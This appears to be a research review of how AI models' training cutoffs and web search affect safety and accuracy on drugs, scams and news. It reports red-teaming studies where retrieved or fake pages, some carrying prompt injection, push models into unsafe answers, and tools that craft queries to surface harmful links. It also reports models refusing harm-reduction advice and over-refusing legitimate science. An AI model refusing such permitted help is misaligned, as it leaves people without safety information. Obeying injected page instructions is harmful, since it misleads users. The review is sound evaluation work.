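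This suggests that general models perform better than narrowly trained ones when the messages change. But the company's data came from a new source, not necessarily from a later date, so the comparison isn't a time-split test. BERT's score may have fallen because the mix of scams was different or because they were labelled differently. King and colleagues' detector shows that a small, specially trained model can keep performing well for several months when the later material comes from a similar source.

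The study's data could support a better test of recency, because it includes 1,270 Reddit posts from January to April 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff. Testers could compare these with similar posts from before the cutoff. They would also need to check whether the scams themselves were new, since a 2024 post may well describe a much older one.

A refusal test for scams would need a different design. Testers could make otherwise identical requests for messages that follow old and new scam scripts. Half of the requests would state that the aim is to trick people, and the rest would omit this, so the model would have to recognise the script as a scam.

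### Advice and refusals about drugs

Drugs are much harder to sort by date than software flaws. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform*, cite United Nations figures showing that the number of known new psychoactive substances rose from 251 in 2012 to 780 by 2016. Many appear and disappear too quickly for official surveys or routine hospital tests to detect them. People online also use several names for the same drug and spell them differently.

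New drugs have no equivalent of a CVE number, which appears on a known day. Wang and colleagues' dataset could help a little. It contains 6,435 dated Reddit posts about drug use, in which a medical toxicologist marked the drug names. Testers could use posts like these to estimate when a name came into use, but they would still need to check that the name referred to a new substance and wasn't just new slang for an old one.

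#### Harm-reduction advice

The most recent study of drug advice, from October 2026, deals with a long-established practice. Harm reduction means helping people who use drugs to avoid the worst consequences, whether or not they stop. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, asked four models 12 questions about filters that lower the risk of infection for people who inject crushed tablets, and about where to get help in the Australian state of Victoria. They scored the answers out of 60 against advice from specialist services:

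| Model | Overall score | General information | Specific situations | Local services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 89% | 93% | 78% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% | 66% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 22% | 11% | 50% | 17% |
| Llama 4 | 18% | 7% | 29% | 25% |

The low scores partly reflect refusals. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 declined to explain how to use a filter, so they lost most of the points for general information. A test that counts unsafe responses would have marked these refusals as safe. Choo and colleagues count them as missing information because the person asking may inject anyway, with a higher risk of infection.

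Some of the low marks were for mistakes rather than refusals, and the high-scoring models made mistakes too. DeepSeek-R1 called the filters unsafe, the opposite of what the services advise. ChatGPT-4o recommended a syringe that would be too small for many tablets.

Only the questions about local services depend much on the date, because clinics open, close and move. Even for those questions, the scores may reflect the products more than the models' training. The researchers used the public versions of the chatbots, some of which may have searched the web. DeepSeek-R1 ran on an outside company's service and pointed the Australian users to American sources.

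Studies of chatbot advice on new drugs can also be out of date by the time they are published. Choo and colleagues collected the answers in July 2025, and the paper came out 15 months later. A new substance could spread and disappear in that time, and companies replace their models more often than that. The researchers suggest that drug services could use a similar scoring sheet to check chatbots themselves without waiting for published research. For a new substance, a service would only have to write new questions and agree on the right answers, although agreeing may be difficult when doctors know little about the drug.

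#### Refusals on controlled substances

For *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) wrote 512 prompts about sensitive science, 86% of them about controlled substances, and counted how often four models refused to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5-turbo 10%, and a small Mistral model none. All four models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

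A higher refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. The prompts mix legitimate and risky subjects because Noever and McKee wanted to find out whether models block useful science as well as harmful requests. Claude's 73% could include many correct refusals and many mistaken ones. Mistral's answers were probably a mix of harmless and harmful ones.

Wording also affected the results. The consistency of the responses fell from 85% when the researchers used one version of a question to 65% when they used five. A time-split test of refusals would have to ask about each drug in several ways, or differences in phrasing could easily look like an effect of the cutoff.

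Neither study tests drugs that appeared after the models' cutoffs. A controlled substance is one that a government has already identified and restricted, and models have usually been trained on years of text about it. The studies don't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request about a newly emerged drug, and whether it would give a worried user sound advice about one.

A time-split test could pair each new drug with an older one that has similar effects and risks, then ask the same harmful and harmless questions about both. Testers would also put the questions to a model with a later training cutoff. If only the earlier model mistook the new drug for something ordinary, or gave worse safety advice about it than about the older drug, the cutoff would be the likely cause.

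## Tests of AI systems that search the web

A model that can search the web can read about a drug or scam that appeared last week, so its training cutoff limits it much less. Researchers call a model that runs its own searches a search agent.

Search can cause harm in two ways. A parent who asks an innocent question about a new drug may get dangerous advice because the model relied on a false, outdated or malicious page. Someone else may ask how to hurt people with the drug, and the model may pass on details from an accurate page. Tests need to measure the two harms separately because better pages would help both the parent and the attacker.

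### The same harmful requests with retrieval off and on

Researchers usually test the attacker's case by sending a model the same harmful requests with retrieval off and then on. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) did this with 5,592 requests and 11 models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text. With retrieval on, the model received five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each request, chosen by keyword search, and was instructed to use only those. Most of the models became much less safe. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

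*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic retrieval, which fetches pages for every request, with a search agent that can decide not to search. On 313 harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B had an unsafe rate of 14.3% without retrieval, 27.3% as a search agent and 51.0% with automatic retrieval.

Both of those studies used Wikipedia. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and told the model which page to fetch. The average unsafe rate of eight downloadable models rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

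| Study | Model | Retrieval off | Retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| An and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| An and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Mistral-NeMo 8B, search agent | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, search agent | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, search agent | 8.8% | 7.9% |
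| Nawal and colleagues | Average of eight models | 28.7% | 47.1% |

The "on" figures for GPT-4o and Claude combine the published rates for safe and unsafe documents, weighted by how often each kind appeared. The studies used different requests and judges, so the figures are mainly comparable within each row.

Refusals show a similar pattern. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 84% on average without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with the web. Most of the drop occurred with Wikipedia alone, which is a fairly tame source. Telling the agents to consider safety before searching and answering raised refusals to between 70% and 75%.

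Search can raise a model's unsafe rate even when the pages contain no information from after its training cutoff. Zhan and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, years before the tested models were trained, yet Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe rate nearly doubled when it became a search agent. Retrieval must have made the model more likely to help with old dangers, or let it look up old details that it hadn't memorised. A rise in the unsafe rate when search is on is therefore poor evidence that the model had been safer because it lacked recent information.

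#### Whether the pages or the instructions are to blame

Turning on retrieval also changes the model's instructions, which tell it to search, read and answer. This change alone could make the model less likely to refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools, and fewer still when the instructions told them to use the tools.

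Nawal and colleagues separated the effect of a page's text from the effect of fetching it by pasting the same page directly into the prompt. On their scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with the pasted page and 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself. The page's text therefore accounts for most of the increase. The score fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in a harmless exchange before receiving the harmful request. The researchers suspect that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has started working on it.

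### Where the dangerous details come from

In An and colleagues' experiment, only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama 3 8B responded unsafely 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. Because safe sets were so much more common, they accompanied 82% of its unsafe responses.

The researchers read a sample of these responses and found two explanations. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a page about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

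Even a page that warns against the harm can have this effect. Nawal and colleagues sorted pages by whether the pages opposed or assisted the request. Pages that opposed it, such as safety warnings, raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, while pages on unrelated subjects left it about the same. In one case, a page on evacuating a building led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details often weren't on the page, so the model must have supplied them.

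The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61.

The first pages about a new drug or scam are often warnings. A warning could help a model recognise an unfamiliar name and refuse, but these results suggest that it could also make the model more likely to answer. On the other hand, a model has fewer details of its own to add about a danger that appeared after its training cutoff. The requests in these experiments were about familiar harms, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger for a new threat.

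#### When the page contains the answer

The most direct evidence on accurate but dangerous pages comes from Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They took 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia answers and put them to five models under four conditions. The model got no documents, documents including the one with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

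| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

On average, the models answered 17% of questions correctly without documents and 66% when they had the right page. Other documents on the same topic didn't help much, so the increase came from the page containing the answer.

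Without search, a model would usually score close to zero on questions about developments after its training cutoff, and the right page could raise its score just as much. This is strong evidence, consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment, that search can remove the protection of not knowing the details. But a real search for an obscure new danger may not find the right page.

Refusal can still protect people when a model's search results contain harmful details. In An and colleagues' experiment, when the retrieved text contained a harmful answer, GPT-4o responded unsafely 38% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 7%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small, downloadable models because sending their questions to commercial models would have broken the companies' terms of service.

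They also looked at why models declined. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one question about causing deaths because the request was harmful. Given pages about gardening, it replied only that the documents didn't cover the subject. Most tests would count both replies as safe. But a model that declines to explain how to misuse a new drug only because its search found nothing may answer once someone publishes a page about it.

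Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judge models, which agreed only moderately about these answers, with Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66. They counted a response as unsafe if at least two of the three judges did. By that measure too, every model was least safe when it had the page with the answer. Only Qwen was clearly less safe with pages on the same topic than with no pages, which partly supports An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can lead to unsafe answers.

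#### Training search agents to refuse

Zhan and colleagues tried to restore refusal through training. They trained one Qwen 2.5 7B search agent with rewards only for correct answers to ordinary questions, and its unsafe rate on the 313 harmful requests was 36.3%. They trained a second agent on harmful requests as well, rewarding safe, helpful replies and penalizing unsafe search queries. Its unsafe rate was 0.2%, and it answered just as many trivia questions correctly.

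The safer agent also ran searches on only 5% of harmful requests, instead of 69%. This would help with a new danger only if the model could tell from the request that it was harmful.

### False and manipulative pages

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a harmless question leads to a bad page. Despite the name, the benchmark is unrelated to Zhan and colleagues' training method. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: covert advertising, biased answers, harmful advice or content, misinformation, and prompt injection (instructions on a page that try to take control of the model). For each case, o4-mini came up with an ordinary question and a plan for a fake web page, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the page. The researchers' software then added the page to five genuine search results, and a judge model checked whether the answer repeated the page's problem.

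They tested 17 models in up to three designs. In the simplest, the system searches for the user's exact question and gives the results to the model. In the second, the model chooses its own searches. The third, called deep research, breaks the question into parts and can search again to fill gaps. The researchers ran this design on only five models, including the four in the table, which gives the unsafe rates:

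| Model | Fixed search | Model chooses searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest unsafe rate in the study, at 90.5%. Among the best models, GPT-5's rate fell from 18.4% with fixed search to 5.0% when it chose its own searches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 19.8% to 4.6%. Further searches probably help because the model can check one page against others.

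These rates apply only when a bad page has already reached the model. Dong and colleagues also kept only cases where the fake page had misled an agent using Qwen3-8B, so the rates are higher than they would be for bad pages in general.

To see how often bad pages turn up, they examined 8,933 top search results and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. If each of five results independently had that chance, at least one would be such a page in

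1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵ = 20%

of searches. Most low-quality pages are probably just shallow or full of advertisements, so dangerous ones would be much rarer. But they do cause real harm. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable page and exposed the developer's private key.

They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with search off and on, without adding any fake pages. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

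#### Warnings and filters

Dong and colleagues found that warning the model in its instructions that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results first cut the unsafe rate by about half, although it caught only 44% of the fake pages. GPT-4.1-mini was also the model that the fake pages misled most often, so it can recognise some bad pages when that is its only task but fails to apply the same judgement while answering a question.

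#### What the test says about cutoffs

Dong and colleagues set each threat after the models' training cutoffs, so the models couldn't check the false claim directly against their training. That may partly explain why misinformation had the highest average unsafe rate of the five risks, 73% in the fixed-search design. But the benchmark has no matching claims from before the cutoff, so it can't measure how much the date matters. The Gemini 2.5 models had later cutoffs than the others but didn't consistently do better.

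A model could also get a good score by distrusting anything new. Some models in Zhang and Stadie's test mistook genuine news for fabrication, and a model like that might reject a true product recall along with the fake page. Dong and colleagues rated the answers for helpfulness, but that rating reflects how useful an answer looks, not whether it is correct. Adding genuine, surprising news to the same test would show whether a model can tell true reports from false ones or simply distrusts both.

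### Outdated pages and failed searches

Search can reintroduce the outdated knowledge it is meant to fix. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 96,124 questions built from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, such as which team a basketball player belongs to. Its search engine holds both old and new versions of the pages.

They tested three models from 2024 on 10,000 of the questions. When Llama 3.1 70B was given a passage with the current answer and an irrelevant passage, it answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, it answered 83% correctly and 10% wrongly. The remaining answers were responses such as "I don't know". The benchmark's score subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones. When irrelevant passages were also included, adding one outdated passage lowered the score of all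 three models by at least 20 points.

The models made these mistakes even though the prompt gave the current date and the date when each page last changed. Passage order also affected scores, in ways that would be hard for a developer to plan for. Putting the newest passage first instead of last raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 61 to 84 but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 62 to 8.

Ranking older pages lower in the search results cut how often an outdated page appeared in the top five from 88% of questions to 50%. However, the current page also appeared less often, dropping from 87% to 70%.

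Most mistakes about basketball teams don't hurt anyone, although Ouyang and colleagues call wrong answers "harmful". The same mistake could be serious for the workers with lead in their blood, where a search might return both an old exposure limit and the new one. Newer models are probably better at handling dates, but an agent that finds only the old page would still have no evidence that the limit had changed.

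A useful page may also not exist yet. Search engines usually return something anyway, so the model gets irrelevant text instead of a clear sign that the search failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages that answered 557 questions and had the search tool reply with a one-sentence refusal. Two Qwen3 models then declined to answer 97% of the time on average, up from 23%, and gave correspondingly fewer wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of declining rose from 28% to 57%.

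The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message and answered from memory. That may work well for questions about long-established facts, like many in this test, but a model would have no reliable memory of a drug that appeared after the cutoff.

### Harmful links in live search products

The USENIX Security paper *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven complete AI search products on the live web, using data from three services that track malicious websites. The products often gave answers containing malicious links, even when the question was harmless. Asking about a web address directly made this more likely, while asking in ordinary language made it slightly less likely.

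The AI search engines were still safer and more useful than traditional ones. This comparison matters because someone who didn't use an AI search engine would probably use a traditional one, where they could click on the same malicious link.

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, looked for questions that seem harmless but lead a model to cite harmful pages. Their tool, CREST-Search, writes questions, checks the answers and linked pages, and revises questions that don't turn up harmful content. The researchers ran 1,500 questions on each of four commercial search models from OpenAI and Google, covering harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They found harmful content in the answer or a linked page for 80.5% of the questions. The figure for the best of four older testing methods was 11.6%.

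Of the problems CREST-Search found, 89.3% involved a harmful link, and 74.7% were harmless answers with a harmful link. The answer itself was harmful in the remaining quarter or so, so a tester who read only the answers would have reported an unsafe rate of about 20% of all questions instead of 80%.

The 80.5% is the success rate of carefully designed questions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use and isn't comparable with results from audits that ask chatbots the questions a typical user might. The comparison with older methods is also unfair to them, since their designers built them to get harmful answers, not harmful links. Ou and colleagues counted a page as harmful if either of two automatic detectors flagged it, but such detectors could flag a news report about a violent attack, which might be the right source to cite.

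The studies by Luo et al. and Ou et al. both test for bad pages, but neither separates new pages from old ones. Malicious sites often come and go quickly, so testers could usefully record when each site appeared and how long search engines kept linking to it.

Luo and colleagues also built a defence, which uses GPT-4.1 to clean up the answer and a separate detector to check the links. It reduced the risk but also removed about 10.7% of the available information. A user might not notice the loss on a well-covered subject, but it could matter more for a new drug or scam, when only a few pages discuss it and the defence may remove one that warns about it.

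## Audits and incidents in public chatbots

An audit tests a chatbot in roughly the form the public uses. The auditor asks questions, often about the latest news, and checks the answers. The answers come from the whole product, which combines a model with web search, safety filters and company instructions that outsiders usually can't see.

An audit shows what people read on their screens better than a laboratory test does, but it is less useful for finding the cause of a mistake. In a laboratory test, researchers change one thing, such as turning retrieval off, and keep everything else the same. An auditor who gets a wrong answer about last week's news can't tell whether the model relied on old training data, the search found a bad page, or a filter interfered.

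Auditors with many questions often send them through an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is faster than typing them into an app. Search and some safeguards may be off when questions come through the API, so the answers may differ from those the public gets.

### False claims before and after a fact check

The British charity Full Fact checks false claims that are spreading online, so it can ask chatbots about a claim before it publishes its own fact check. In August 2026, it published the results of questioning versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok before and after its articles came out (Full Fact, 2026). It lists 39 mistakes, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some of the mistakes involve several models.

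More than half of the mistakes concern pictures or video. Grok accepted an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer as real, and four models said footage of a march in September 2025 showed another march in May 2026. In these cases the chatbots accepted events that hadn't happened, rather than denying real ones. More recent training wouldn't necessarily help a model spot a fake picture.

The fall from 33 mistakes to six doesn't give a rate of improvement, because Full Fact gives no total for the claims it tested. Following individual claims is more informative. For four of them, the list names the models that got the claim wrong at each stage:

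| False claim | Models wrong before | Models wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | 4 | 2 |
| Footage of the 2025 march shows the 2026 march | 4 | 1 |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | 3 | 1 |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | 1 | 1 |

When Full Fact asked every model again, mistakes on these claims fell from 12 to five, even though these were the ones where errors lasted longest. The models that improved may have found the fact checks or answered differently by chance. Full Fact ran the test through APIs, so people using the apps may have seen better or worse answers.

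AI search summaries can miss misinformation even after a fact check has been published. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the charity Full Fact ran image searches on stills from misleading videos it had already checked. Google's AI summaries failed to identify what was wrong with at least ten of the clips.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

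Most auditors ask each question once. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes political balance.

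Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, the same kind of failure as the outdated limit for lead in workers' blood. Several also described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. A few answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped answering coherently.

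The study asked each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which gives 70 × 22 = 1,540 answers per chatbot. These answers are good evidence of how consistent chatbots are from day to day, but 22 questions are weak evidence of how often they are wrong about British public life in general. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about audits that ask each question only once.

With daily questions, Full Fact could measure recency more directly by counting how many days each chatbot's answers took to reflect a rule change during the ten weeks.

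### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better than many people expected in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one (did this happen?) and one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard entered all 30 questions by hand into six chatbots with web access, and NPR ran them through four search engines.

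NPR checked whether each answer opened accurately, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. Russia had shelled the monastery, and every chatbot that was asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" pointed out that the premise was wrong.

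*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed to do so in 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). If all the results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only two or three times in a hundred. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the results cover only 15 stories and so aren't independent.

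The two percentages also rest on different standards. A page of search results passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, even though a reader might click on another link. The comparison left out about 30 muddled chatbot answers. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about a quarter, though a stricter standard would presumably raise the search engines' rate too.

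The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories, but they did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Results varied widely between products. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the story, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. Microsoft said its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The questions NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit.

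NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, as in the experiments with fake search results. But the same pattern would appear if some stories had little other coverage for Claude to find.

### Same-day news from the BBC

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on true news stories within about a day of publication. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services in different languages. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day about specific details in the articles, such as a number or a place. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI answered all 2,100 questions through APIs, with web search on.

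Four models got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6% and Grok 4 with 95.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its 0.6-point lead means little. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked the questions about the United States and Canada again with search off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, but the models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. New developments often involve people and disputes that a model already has information about, and the answer options give further clues.

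Answer options raised accuracy even with search on. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions both ways, and accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

In more than 70% of the errors, the search found nothing useful or found a page on the same subject with different details. Confused dates and outdated facts accounted for only 1.8%, although Suzgun and colleagues think other categories contain some more. Every model scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89% to 91% for the other languages, often because it relied on English pages that reported different figures. Sending all the questions from American servers may have made those pages more likely to appear.

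#### Questions with a mistake in them

For another test, the researchers altered one fact in each question, such as the organisation responsible for a statistic. They added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and counted that as the right choice. They also checked whether the model noticed the mistake in its written reasoning:

| Model | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right option |
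|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days. GPT-5's score of 19% is barely better than guessing among six options.

Part of the drop comes from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed most of the mistakes but often chose one of the other options anyway. A chatbot that gave the statistic and corrected its source would have answered well in a conversation, but this test would have marked it wrong. The format is a weaker excuse for GPT-5, which accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

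### Voting questions

Just before the American midterm elections, McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about the practical details of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7% or 8%.

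Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version, which suggests that the interface was not the main cause of the results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's in-house election test, on which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored almost perfectly, measures refusals rather than the accuracy of answers. A model could answer every legitimate question with the previous election's deadline and still score well.

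A chatbot's answer can be "wrong or outdated" for several reasons, including old training data and old web pages. A time-split test could help separate these causes by comparing answers about states that changed their voting rules after a model's training cutoff with answers about states that didn't.

An earlier audit, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024), covered that year's British general election. Two chatbots answered correctly 78% and 83% of the time, while Gemini often declined to answer. These results do not establish a clear trend over time.

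### Why the results differ so much

A reader could take these audits as proof that chatbots are very reliable on current events or that they are hopeless. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) adds one of the worst results, from a study by Forum AI of four chatbots and more than 3,100 questions. The table gives the share of answers that fell short in some of the 2026 audits:

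| Audit | Subject | What counted against the chatbot | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February | Same-day news | Wrong option | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February | Same-day news with one fact altered | Any option except "Insufficient information" | 30% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Forum AI, May | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
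| Forum AI, May | Elections | Any failure of accuracy, balance or choice of sources | 90% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | Foreign propaganda | No challenge to the false story | 7% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | Foreign propaganda | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

The two Forum AI rows cover the same set of answers, as do the two NPR rows, so the gap within each pair comes entirely from scoring. Judges can also disagree about a single answer. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, but several paragraphs later said it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR's rules allow an answer like this to be rated as muddled, while NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts it as misinformation if a false claim comes with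 only a cautious caveat.

#### How long the claim has been around

NPR's leading questions and the altered BBC questions both contain a false premise, and timing probably explains much of the gap between them. NPR's stories had been circulating for up to seven months, and NewsGuard had already checked them. The researchers had just invented the mistakes in the altered BBC questions, so no web page corrected them.

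Chatbots seem to be most vulnerable to false claims in the first few days after the claims appear. In a June 2025 audit by NewsGuard (2025), six of 11 chatbots repeated a claim that China had sent a military plane to Iran, six days after the claim appeared. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other news organisations also cover, so the fact checks may explain only part of the difference.

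#### Whether a refusal counts as a failure

NewsGuard runs a regular audit with ten false claims. It asks about each claim in the role of a curious user, someone who already believes the claim, and someone who wants to spread it. The last prompt tests whether the chatbot will help with a harmful request, which NPR's questions did not. This alone could make NewsGuard's usual results look worse than NPR's.

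From August 2024 to August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) reported. Over the same period, the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The remaining answers were debunks:

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no judgement | 31% | 0% |
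| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

In the first row, the share of false responses about doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. But NewsGuard's June 2025 report also counted non-answers as failures, and by that measure the chatbots improved, with the fail rate falling from 49% to 35%. Excluding non-answers, the false share rose from 26% (18 / 69) to 35%. The chatbots therefore answered more questions and were also wrong more often when they answered, perhaps because the questions they used to decline were the hard ones.

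beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* gives the explanation of NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, who said that chatbots used to cite their data cutoffs or decline sensitive topics but now search the web, where they find planted falsehoods. This would mean that a cutoff had once offered some protection, by making chatbots admit that they didn't know. The audits can't confirm it, because the companies changed more than one thing. As Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes, they also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining.

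### Incidents as case reports

An incident is a single harmful or badly wrong answer that somebody noticed. In several well-known ones, a chatbot denied a recent event or was unaware of it:

- **July 2024:** After a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania, Meta's assistant told some users that the attack hadn't happened. Meta said that it had set the assistant not to answer questions about the shooting, but that some wrong answers got through.
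- **December 2024:** ChatGPT described the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh as still active, months after his death. The mistake came up in a BBC test that The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes.
- **2025:** Three chatbots named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.
- **2026:** Grok told Full Fact that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

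Other incidents involved false claims about events still unfolding. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok generated the false claim that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in several states. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, complained to Elon Musk in a public letter, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Outdated training data is the most obvious explanation for the answers about the pope and the mayor, because both had once been true. But it can't be the whole explanation if the chatbot could search, since a search would normally return the current office-holder. The chatbot may not have searched, or it may have found an old page.

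#### The voice assistant and the plug

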